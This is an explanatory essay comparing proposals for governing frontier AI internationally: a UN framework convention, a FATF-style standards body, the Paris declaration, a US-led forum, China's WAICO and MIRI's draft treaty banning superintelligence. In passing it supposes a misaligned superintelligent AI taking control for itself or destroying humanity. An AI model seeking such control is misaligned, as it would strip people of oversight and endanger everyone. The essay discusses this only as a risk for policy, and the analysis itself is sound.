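For AI, inspectors would probably keep accounts of chips instead of uranium. The blog Continuations argues that this would be easier, because advanced AI chips pass through supply chains with only a few chokepoints. Inspectors would make routine visits to declared data centres and could demand access at short notice if something looked suspicious. Counting chips would show them where someone could train a powerful model, but finding out what the chips are doing is a harder technical problem.

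### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a more gradual approach at the UN General Assembly on 26 September. He told delegates that it was "too late to call for a halt", given superpower rivalry and the money at stake, and asked them to consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards instead (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also thought the world might need an institution to set common technical standards, and mentioned the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

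A framework convention is a treaty in which countries agree on principles and set up institutions, but leave most of the specific obligations for later. The climate convention of 1992, for example, committed countries to a general aim and a yearly conference. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding emission limits for rich countries, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 every country sets its own target. A framework convention on AI would let governments begin before they agreed on thresholds or inspections.

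Balakrishnan wanted all states to have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or much money. The climate convention gives small states a real voice. Its members never agreed on a voting rule for their main decisions, so they decide by consensus. A determined group of small countries can therefore hold up a text, but so can a large oil producer. The United States joined the convention, never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and left the Paris Agreement twice. In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the convention itself.

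A framework convention is a poor tool for controlling other countries, since nothing important happens without their agreement. It can also be slow. The first binding emissions limits were agreed more than five years after the climate convention, and took about seven more years to come into force. Frontier AI could change beyond recognition in that time. A convention could move faster if a technical committee could update standards without ratification, but members would then have to watch who sat on the committee.

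### Trager's standards body

Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a quicker route in Foreign Affairs on 3 December. He thinks the United States and China are unlikely to sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development soon, but that governments could set up a standards body within months through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. It would be modelled on the organisations that set rules for aviation, shipping and finance.

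Members would first agree on public safety standards. They might ban the development of models that pose serious biological risks, and require monitoring and safety evaluations by outside experts. They could also demand strict supervision and a reliable shutdown method for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next generation of AI with little human involvement. Each government would then write the standards into its own law.

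The body would review governments, not companies. To find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents, for example, it would read American laws and executive orders rather than send inspectors to California. It would then certify the countries that met the standards and publicly name those that did not.

The penalty would be loss of trade. Members could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains ran through poorly regulated countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. Trager notes that many countries make something the industry needs. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, Germany its optical equipment, South Korea its memory systems, and Japan and Taiwan their chipmaking materials. Countries that complied would get access to advanced models, computing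 power and trade agreements.

The existence of a law does not show that companies obey it, so Trager also proposes monitoring them. According to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian account of his proposal, firms that rent out chips and servers would analyse activity on their systems and report violations, much as banks report suspicious payments. Because every member would impose the same duty, no firm would lose customers to a less watchful competitor. A worldwide register of computing power could follow. But some AI developers own their data centres and would be reporting on themselves. And if the reports went to national authorities, as they do in banking, American officials would receive most of them.

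Trager believes the body would be strongest with the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power. He would give both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but no exemption from the rules. He thinks their trading partners could persuade them to join, and that membership would help them sell their technology abroad. Trump has left some room for this. In Shenzhen in November, soon after rejecting global rules, he spoke of "common guardrails" with China, according to il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*.

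Permanent seats and consensus would be the weak points of this design. Under pure consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding that it had broken the rules. The OECD's convention against bribery offers a partial remedy. According to the IPS Journal article, the convention's members approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", so a country cannot block its own assessment alone, though it could with the support of one ally.

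The power to cut off trade also makes the body less limited than it first appears. India had another supplier to turn to when it lost American nuclear fuel, but a listed country would have none if Trager's members kept their promises. The body would have considerable power over countries that import AI, while the two largest producers could defend themselves inside it. Publishing the standards and the reasons for each listing would make abuse easier to notice, but would not give a listed country another supplier.

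Trager considers the body worthwhile even if the United States and China stay out, because American and Chinese companies would still want customers and components from Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states. In the commentary that PYMNTS summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr similarly argue that countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa should make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. Carrying out this threat would harm those countries, since they would lose many of the best models. It would work mainly if enough countries acted together that the companies lost more than the countries did.

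Trager accepts that his plan could not provide checks as reliable as those on nuclear material. It also could not stop secret government programmes unless members tracked chips and inspected sites as well. He sees the plan as preparation for stricter measures and a later treaty organisation.

### The record of the Financial Action Task Force

The closest precedent for Trager's plan is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Members assess one another's laws and authorities. In June 2026, for example, they adopted evaluations of Canada and Turkey, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

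FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out a plan to fix them. The worst cases go on a "black list", and members must examine transactions with those countries more closely. The FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters* describes banks as unofficial enforcers of FATF's findings. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the partners it needs to make dollar payments, so many banks leave listed countries.

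There is good evidence that this pressure changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing into line with FATF's standards sooner than unlisted countries did. The International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing also reduced the money flowing into a country, by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

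It is much less clear whether the new laws reduce crime. In 2022 FATF reported that 52 per cent of the countries it had assessed had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were applying them effectively. A commentary in Wired-Gov's *Beyond Integrity* (2026) urged Britain, which took over the presidency in July, to refocus FATF's mandate on reducing crime. An AI body that judged countries mainly by their laws could make the same mistake and certify a country whose regulator had never examined a frontier model.

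Some governments have also used FATF's standards against their critics. One standard deals with terrorists' abuse of charities and other non-profit groups, which it described as "particularly vulnerable" until 2016. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that it presented as a response to FATF's criticism. The law let the interior minister suspend non-profit staff facing terrorism charges, which Turkish prosecutors often bring against activists. Earlier that year Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the account records of dozens of organisations and individuals, including journalists.

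FATF had not asked for either measure. It still put Turkey on the grey list in 2021, and urged it to supervise non-profit groups according to their actual risk. FATF has also rewritten the standard to discourage blanket restrictions. But it could not prevent a government from using an international obligation to justify what that government already wanted to do. Governments could misuse AI standards in the same way, for instance by using a duty to watch for people planning biological attacks as an excuse to read dissidents' conversations with AI systems.

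Influence over the lists is also unequal. About 160 of the jurisdictions that apply FATF's standards are not members. They belong to regional groups but have no vote of their own when FATF decides whom to list. All 15 jurisdictions on its first black list, in 2000, were non-members, including tiny states such as Nauru and Niue. Politics also affects decisions about larger countries. FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in 2018 after China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections, and India's foreign minister later said Pakistan was there because of India. FATF suspended Russia in 2023 but repeatedly left it off the black list despite Ukrainian requests.

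FATF has become somewhat fairer. It has since grey-listed members such as Turkey and South Africa, and in 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on richer countries. The hardest case is the United States, a founding member. In March, while the country's evaluation was under way, Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* called FATF one of the few outside checks on the United States. Bullough, in *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*, writes that the Trump administration has broken an American promise to make shell companies more transparent. But no bank can stop doing business with the United States as it might with Nauru, because FATF's lists get their force from the dollar.

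Narrow mandates can also grow. FATF began with drug money, added terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks and later took on the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Foreign Policy's *Could the Financial Action Task Force Save UN Sanctions?* (2025) suggested that it might even fill the gap left by a paralysed Security Council. None of FATF's expansions required a treaty change, so few parliaments had a chance to object. Trager's body would be quick to create because it needs no treaty, and its mandate could be expanded just as quickly for the same reason.

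### Companies and rich states at the table

On 23 September, two days after the Støre and Stubb call, the Security Council discussed AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed its members. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' warnings but wanted every country to license AI companies and shut out those that failed basic safety requirements.

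The IPS Journal article criticises the Council for hearing from the same executives who were racing to build more powerful systems. The only briefer from outside the industry was Yoshua Bengio. Apart from representatives of member countries, no women spoke, nor did anyone from civil society or the developing world. The writer adds that the Council could easily have invited Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio. The discussion concentrated on loss of control and other security risks, and left out jobs, inequality and discrimination.

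The executives had a good reason to be there, since their companies know more about these models and their failures than any government does. Kratsios told the same meeting, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." But if governments learn about AI mainly from the companies, they will tend to adopt the companies' view of which problems matter. An agency with its own technical staff could reduce that dependence.

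Companies had a more formal role on 9 November, when President Macron hosted a remote meeting of governments and AI developers. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting declaration, also known as the Paris Call. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

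The signatories made three main commitments. They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers will disclose known risks and install ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies will share warnings of serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Oversight stays with national authorities. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" at the international level.

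France, Japan and the United Kingdom had been absent from the Støre and Stubb launch, so their signatures widened the coalition. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

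Sierra Leone was the only poor country among the nine governments. The Elders, a group of former leaders, want a more inclusive global dialogue because they do not think AI should be a race between "a handful of countries or companies". The narrow membership does limited harm while the declaration is voluntary, and other governments can still sign. It would be a more serious problem if governments adopted Macron's later proposal to make these principles a condition of selling in a market, because eight rich governments, Sierra Leone and nine AI companies would then have set the terms for everyone else.

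## Bodies led by the United States or China

Trager's standards body could start without the United States or China, but other people think an international body will achieve little unless a leading AI power founds and leads it. Only such a country can give orders to the main developers, and it can offer other countries access to the technology as a reward for joining. Sam Altman wants the United States to lead an international forum of this kind. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is still being set up. Supporters of each say it would stop a few countries or companies from controlling AI, but each would give one government a special position.

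### Why a leader might be necessary

The economist Charles Kindleberger made a similar argument about the world economy in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the depression of the 1930s was so deep and long partly because Britain could no longer lend in a crisis and keep its markets open, while the United States could have done so but would not. Every country gains from a stable system but would rather let others maintain it. A very large country may gain enough to take on most of that job itself.

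In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane agreed that a dominant power makes international institutions easier to create. But he argued that members can keep them going after that power declines, because new ones would be hard to build. A leader may therefore be needed mainly at the start, while its privileges can last much longer. For example, the permanent seats on the UN Security Council still reflect who won the Second World War.

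Kindleberger's argument also requires a leader that is willing to lead. That is a problem for Altman's plan.

### Altman's forum

In the first version of its plan, in May 2026, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about vulnerabilities, coordinate policy on high-risk uses, and keep the two countries talking when relations were bad.

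On 17 June, leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had lunch with AI executives at their summit in Évian, France. Days earlier, the US government had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said after the lunch that there was growing agreement on a forum where "different democratic countries" could work on standards. He hoped the standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on access to models and on a chip trade that excluded China, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*.

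Altman set out the plan in the Financial Times on 1 July. Government representatives and independent experts would take part in the forum, which would set standards, provide expert analysis of AI capabilities and risks, and supply the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". This wording neither names nor excludes China, and Altman modelled the forum partly on the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined. But two weeks later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* of building a "US-led democratic AI stack".

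According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman argued that no single country should dominate AI and that the forum could be "a governance mechanism over the labs". At Évian he had urged leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"*. The forum could well reduce the power of the companies, which now make many safety decisions themselves. It seems less likely to reduce the power of the United States, which can already withhold American models from other countries. If the United States led the forum, it could present its conditions as international rules.

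The leaders at Évian seem to have been receptive. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. He compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he once chaired. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. Macron argued that nobody would pay for American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said the United States was leading China, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. But much of the evidence that leaders agreed comes from Lehane, who was promoting the idea.

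Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris declaration in November without the United States. On 21 September, OpenAI again called for a US-led coalition (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Trump rejected any such scheme the next day, so the coalition lacks the support of the US government, which would have to lead it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

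China moved faster. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, had joined by early August. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet.

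Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to include developing countries that have been left out of AI governance. A commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (2026) argued that AI governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology and badly underrepresents these countries. China's answer is "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", meaning that all countries should help make the rules and gain from the technology. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the organisation as a response to developing countries' calls to close the gap in digital technology and AI.

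This argument has support outside China. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative. That initiative stressed each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI.

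Governments that joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) have mostly given practical reasons. Uzbekistan expects to gain technology partnerships, foreign expertise and advanced technology, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan becomes co-founder of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Ethiopia's technology ministry said the country's membership reflected its commitment to AI and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that are being left behind.

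The help promised so far is modest. Xi pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That would be about seven places per country a year if they were shared equally among the 134 countries in the main UN bloc of developing countries. The pledge came from China rather than WAICO, so China may decide who receives the places.

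The most detailed description of WAICO's founding agreement comes from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities: building countries' AI skills, matching suppliers of technology with countries that need it, and supporting the UN. None of these involves testing frontier models or restraining the companies that build them. Members therefore give up little, which may help explain why so many joined so quickly.

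Any state can join WAICO. Its Council will make decisions and its Secretariat will carry them out. The Council can also admit observers and create working groups. Neither SESEC nor China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes the rules for voting, funding, staffing, amending the agreement or withdrawing from it.

China's influence could depend heavily on those rules. If each of the 38 members had one vote and decisions needed two thirds, China would need 25 others to pass a measure, and any 13 members could block it. If votes depended on financial contributions, China might be able to block decisions alone. It can block the most important decisions at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Beijing-based lender it founded a decade ago, because they need 75 per cent of the votes and China has about 26 per cent.

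The bank has lent heavily to India, one of China's main rivals, which suggests that a body led by China need not serve only China's friends. But in 2023 its Canadian communications director resigned, alleging that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied this, and Canada suspended its participation.

### Who would write the rules

Lehane's article describes how American rules could become international ones. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. The main elements they share are published risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and Illinois alone also requires independent verification of key disclosures. OpenAI hopes that Congress will turn these elements, including independent audits, into a national law, which would then become the basis for a US-led international framework. Under this plan, other governments would join the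 discussion after American politicians had made most of the choices. They could still ask for changes, but each change would reopen a compromise made in Washington.

AI companies would also have a lot of influence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Developers would give it their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a requirement (Görgen, 2026, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*). In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would be based on the American body that oversees brokers and investment firms. Brokers pay for that body, but a federal agency supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Foreign governments would have no such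 power over an American AI standards body unless a treaty gave it to them.

Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's industry ministry, objects that the United States is building its system of AI governance "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote". He argues that AI companies have designed the institutions that are supposed to regulate them. He fears that bodies created in Washington and its allied forums would manage the economic upheaval from AI for their members and leave everyone else with the costs. Lehane says democratic governments, "not solely" AI companies, should make the critical decisions. This answers Görgen's objection to company power better than his objection to American power, because Brazilians can't vote in US congressional elections.

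Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the companies' offer self-serving but useful. It recommends that the G7 accept, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. It argues that the standards should cover how companies behave in the market as well as technical safety. For example, they could require AI companies to give other developers access to computing power and to undergo audits of their conduct. The commentary cites FATF and the Basel Committee as precedents.

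The two conditions need to be met together. If American officials and companies wrote the standards and other countries enforced them by restricting trade, enforcement would increase American power. Foreign governments would gain more if they could also enforce the standards against American companies, for instance by keeping untested models out of their markets.

China could also influence WAICO's rules less formally. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an account from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, compares WAICO to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and asks whether members will simply adopt Chinese standards. This could happen even with equal voting, if China were the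 only member with enough engineers to draft a standard and Chinese companies were the first to offer products that met it. Brazil, Russia and some other members have more expertise than most and could check Chinese drafts. Training engineers from other members would help too, although those who learn only on Chinese systems may come to prefer them.

### Who could lose access, and who could leave

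Under Altman's formula, a country could lose access to American AI by refusing to join the forum or by breaking its rules. A company could also lose access, perhaps because of something its government had done. Altman has not said who would decide that a member had broken the rules or whether the member could appeal.

The forum could still improve on the June order, which foreign users had no way to challenge. It could require notice, reasons and a hearing, and promise access to every country that met published conditions. These protections would be most useful if they bound the US government. If the Commerce Secretary could still restrict exports on security grounds, a member that had followed every rule could lose its access.

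WAICO has less power over its members. Neither SESEC nor RCC describes a rule making access to Chinese AI depend on membership. China promotes its low-cost open models as a public good, and it cannot switch off copies that other countries have downloaded. It could still withhold newer models, hardware, maintenance and online services. In 2025, during its trade dispute with the United States, it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

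A country that left Altman's forum would presumably lose the access that membership provides, and leaving would become harder as its hospitals, banks and government offices came to rely on American models. The United States, however, could leave and still have the models. A member that left WAICO could keep the open models it had downloaded but might lose training and partnerships. Countries that have signed the agreement but not ratified it can usually still decide not to join, so leaving may be easier now than it will be later.

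### What the host would control

WAICO will have its permanent headquarters in Shanghai. China will therefore control who can enter the country to work there or attend meetings, and it will provide the building's security and communications. Host countries normally promise not to interfere with an international organisation's work, but they do not always keep that promise. In 1988, the United States refused the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN General Assembly in New York, so the Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. WAICO's members could also meet elsewhere, but moving the Secretariat and its records would be much harder.

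A government can also pressure its own citizens who work for an international body, wherever the body is based. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of France-based Interpol, when he visited China. Interpol received his resignation while he was in custody. A Chinese court later convicted him of taking bribes, and his wife says the case was political. If many of WAICO's staff are Chinese, rules on staff independence may do little to protect them from their own government.

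Altman's forum has no headquarters, and where it is based might matter less than where the American companies and data centres are. Even if it met in Geneva under a Kenyan director, its members would still depend on models that the US government could order companies to withhold. If the US government objected, the forum could keep its promise of access only if it had its own copies of the models and somewhere outside the United States to run them. WAICO would be in a similar position with any Chinese model that was not openly available.

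### Rival bodies or rival blocs

Two suppliers can limit each other's power over other countries. Suppose access to American AI is worth 100 to a country, Chinese AI is worth 80 and switching would cost 10. If China asked for nothing in return, the country would be better off switching once American demands cost it more than 30. Without a Chinese alternative, it might put up with demands costing nearly 100.

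The protection shrinks if switching becomes harder or if the two leaders make similar demands. If the two bodies adopted incompatible standards and the cost of switching rose to 50, the country would tolerate American demands of up to 70. If China's conditions instead cost the country 20, the limit would rise from 30 to 50.

Egypt benefited from this kind of rivalry during the Cold War. After the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union eventually supplied the money and engineers, but Egypt also came to rely heavily on the Soviet Union. A country that turns to a second supplier can thus become dependent on that supplier instead.

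Countries are so far only partly divided over AI. Brazil and Kenya took part in the G7 talks in June and signed WAICO's agreement in July. Kenya and South Africa, another founding member of WAICO, also backed the Støre and Stubb call in September. WAICO's reported aims would not prevent its members from using American AI or joining other bodies. But the 37 WAICO members that SESEC listed in August included no G7 country and none of India, Egypt and South Korea, which had also attended the June talks.

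Amodei's proposal for a chip trade that excludes China could push countries towards blocs. If buyers of American chips had to promise not to use Chinese technology, countries would have to choose between the suppliers instead of bargaining with both. Security could justify some restrictions, since a chip sent to one country can end up in another. A narrow ban on passing American chips to China would address that risk while leaving countries free to use Chinese models. Compatible standards would also help, and RCC lists compatibility between systems among WAICO's functions.

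Even if the two bodies left other countries free to choose, they would do little to restrain the United States and China. WAICO could not inspect American laboratories, and a forum of democracies could not inspect Chinese ones. Each body might also avoid strict safety rules for fear of losing members to the other. OpenAI's May proposal would have put both countries in the same body, but under American leadership. WAICO is formally open to the United States, but the US government has shown no interest in joining.

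## The case for an international ban on superintelligence

Most of the agencies and forums proposed so far would regulate the race to build superintelligence without stopping it. Supporters of a ban think nobody should build superintelligence. If it does not exist, no government or company can use it to dominate other countries, and no superintelligent AI can take control for itself. But somebody would have to enforce the ban, and the enforcer might become dominant instead.

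The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a 15-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe the treaty as an illustration and its numbers as guesses. Their main fear is misaligned AI, but they also want time to deal with other dangers, including concentration of power.

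### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the computing used in training. It measures this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
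| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train a model |
| More than 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may give an existing model this much further training |
| More than 10²² FLOP, up to those limits | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing |
| 10²² FLOP or less | No approval needed |

Developers had already exceeded the draft's highest limit when it appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. Under the draft, companies could keep running these models but not train bigger ones. If a training run needed approval, the company would have to submit its training code, open its data to inspection and use only approved techniques.

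Under the draft treaty, the American and Chinese governments would each have a veto over every medium-sized training run in the world. An American inspector could reject a Brazilian company's model to protect an American competitor, without having to give a reason. The treaty's technical body may permit larger runs for activities that its director considers safe, such as medical technology, and only the two governments can overrule it. If they colluded, they could stretch this exception to build models that everyone else was forbidden to build.

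### Control of chips

Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve each move. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

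These rules would give the two leading governments great economic power. Together, they could cap the world's yearly production of AI chips and have chips fitted with a remote off switch, for use when inspectors could not confirm what the chips were doing. If hospitals and banks depended on those chips, the threat of a shutdown could force a country to accept demands unrelated to AI safety. Either government alone could stop a third country from buying the machines needed to make its own chips, because both must approve such sales.

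### Restrictions on research

Limits on computing power would not work for long if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Restricted research could be monitored or banned, and people could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Applied work, such as drug discovery, could continue.

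To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, monitor where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, although leading AI conferences attract about 70,000 people.

The technical body would decide what counts as banned research and could change the definition. A dominant member could use that power to ban work that helped its competitors, and its interviewers could learn those competitors' trade secrets. Governments could also use the rules to intimidate scientists at home. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make a ban last.

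### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto the technical body. They could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend some meetings but would have no vote, so a hostile majority of the treaty's members could not force a decision. The greater danger is that the two governments would agree with each other at everyone else's expense.

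Either government could also block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because such inspections need the Council's consent. The draft expects both governments to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and requires the technical body to pass them everything it learns. The treaty would therefore entitle them to whatever the inspectors collected, whereas in Iraq American technicians hid their antennas from UNSCOM's leaders.

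The director would have some protection from being dismissed as José Bustani was, because both governments would have to agree to it. But either government could refuse the director a second four-year term. In an urgent case, the director could immediately change the training limits for up to 30 days.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects where power lies. They argue that no agreement could work without both the United States and China, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly. They expect that other powerful states might join the Council. Their argument explains why the two countries need vetoes, but not why everyone else should go without a vote. If amendments also required a majority of the other members, those members would have a vote and both vetoes would remain intact.

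In one respect the draft is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its ban on superintelligence would also bind the two strongest countries. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher describes the nuclear treaty as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons while other countries got nuclear power in compensation.

### Countries that refuse or leave

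A ban would not last if some countries ignored it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Countries outside the treaty would therefore normally get no AI chips or chip-making equipment. They would also need the technical body's authorisation to buy other advanced chips, which include those in ordinary smartphones. The two Council members could use these restrictions to punish a country that had no interest in superintelligence but objected to having no vote.

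If sanctions failed, or there was no time for them, any member with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence could use force, such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The draft requires the attack to be necessary and proportionate, forbids using it to take territory or change a government, and makes the attacker explain itself publicly. Other members promise not to retaliate. But the attacker judges the evidence first, and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

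Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent. UNSCOM's inspectors never returned after the bombing, so force can also end the monitoring that a ban depends on.

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over. After it left, other countries could still attack it if they had evidence it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. For every country except perhaps the two strongest, the treaty would be supranational control, because leaving it would not free a country from the ban.

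The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. But the agreement doesn't include these conditions, and both governments would have to agree to end the ban. Either could therefore keep it in force after the danger had passed, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto the lifting of sanctions.

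### Would a ban lead to global surveillance?

In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail, because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and more people are able to try. On this view, a ban would create the inspectors, informers and military powers that a world government would need, and Caplan's fear of a tyranny with no outside rivals would apply to the ban.

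Dean Ball adds that a ban lasting only until superintelligence is safe would require an approved place to develop it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he thinks this would give a group of governments, which already have armies and police, a monopoly on the technology. He calls that "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". MIRI's plan partly supports his argument, since another of its suggested conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored development project.

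Supporters reply that they want to monitor a small industry, not the general public. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban today would not have to be very invasive, because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It adds that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a similar case in the magazine *Persuasion*, noting that Western countries and other democracies control most of the narrow supply chain.

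The figures in the draft's commentary support this argument in the case of large data centres. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. Intelligence agencies could probably find any site with 10,000 H100s. They might miss one with 1,000 and would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Enforcing the 16-chip limit would therefore take informers, sales records and undercover police, as well as satellites.

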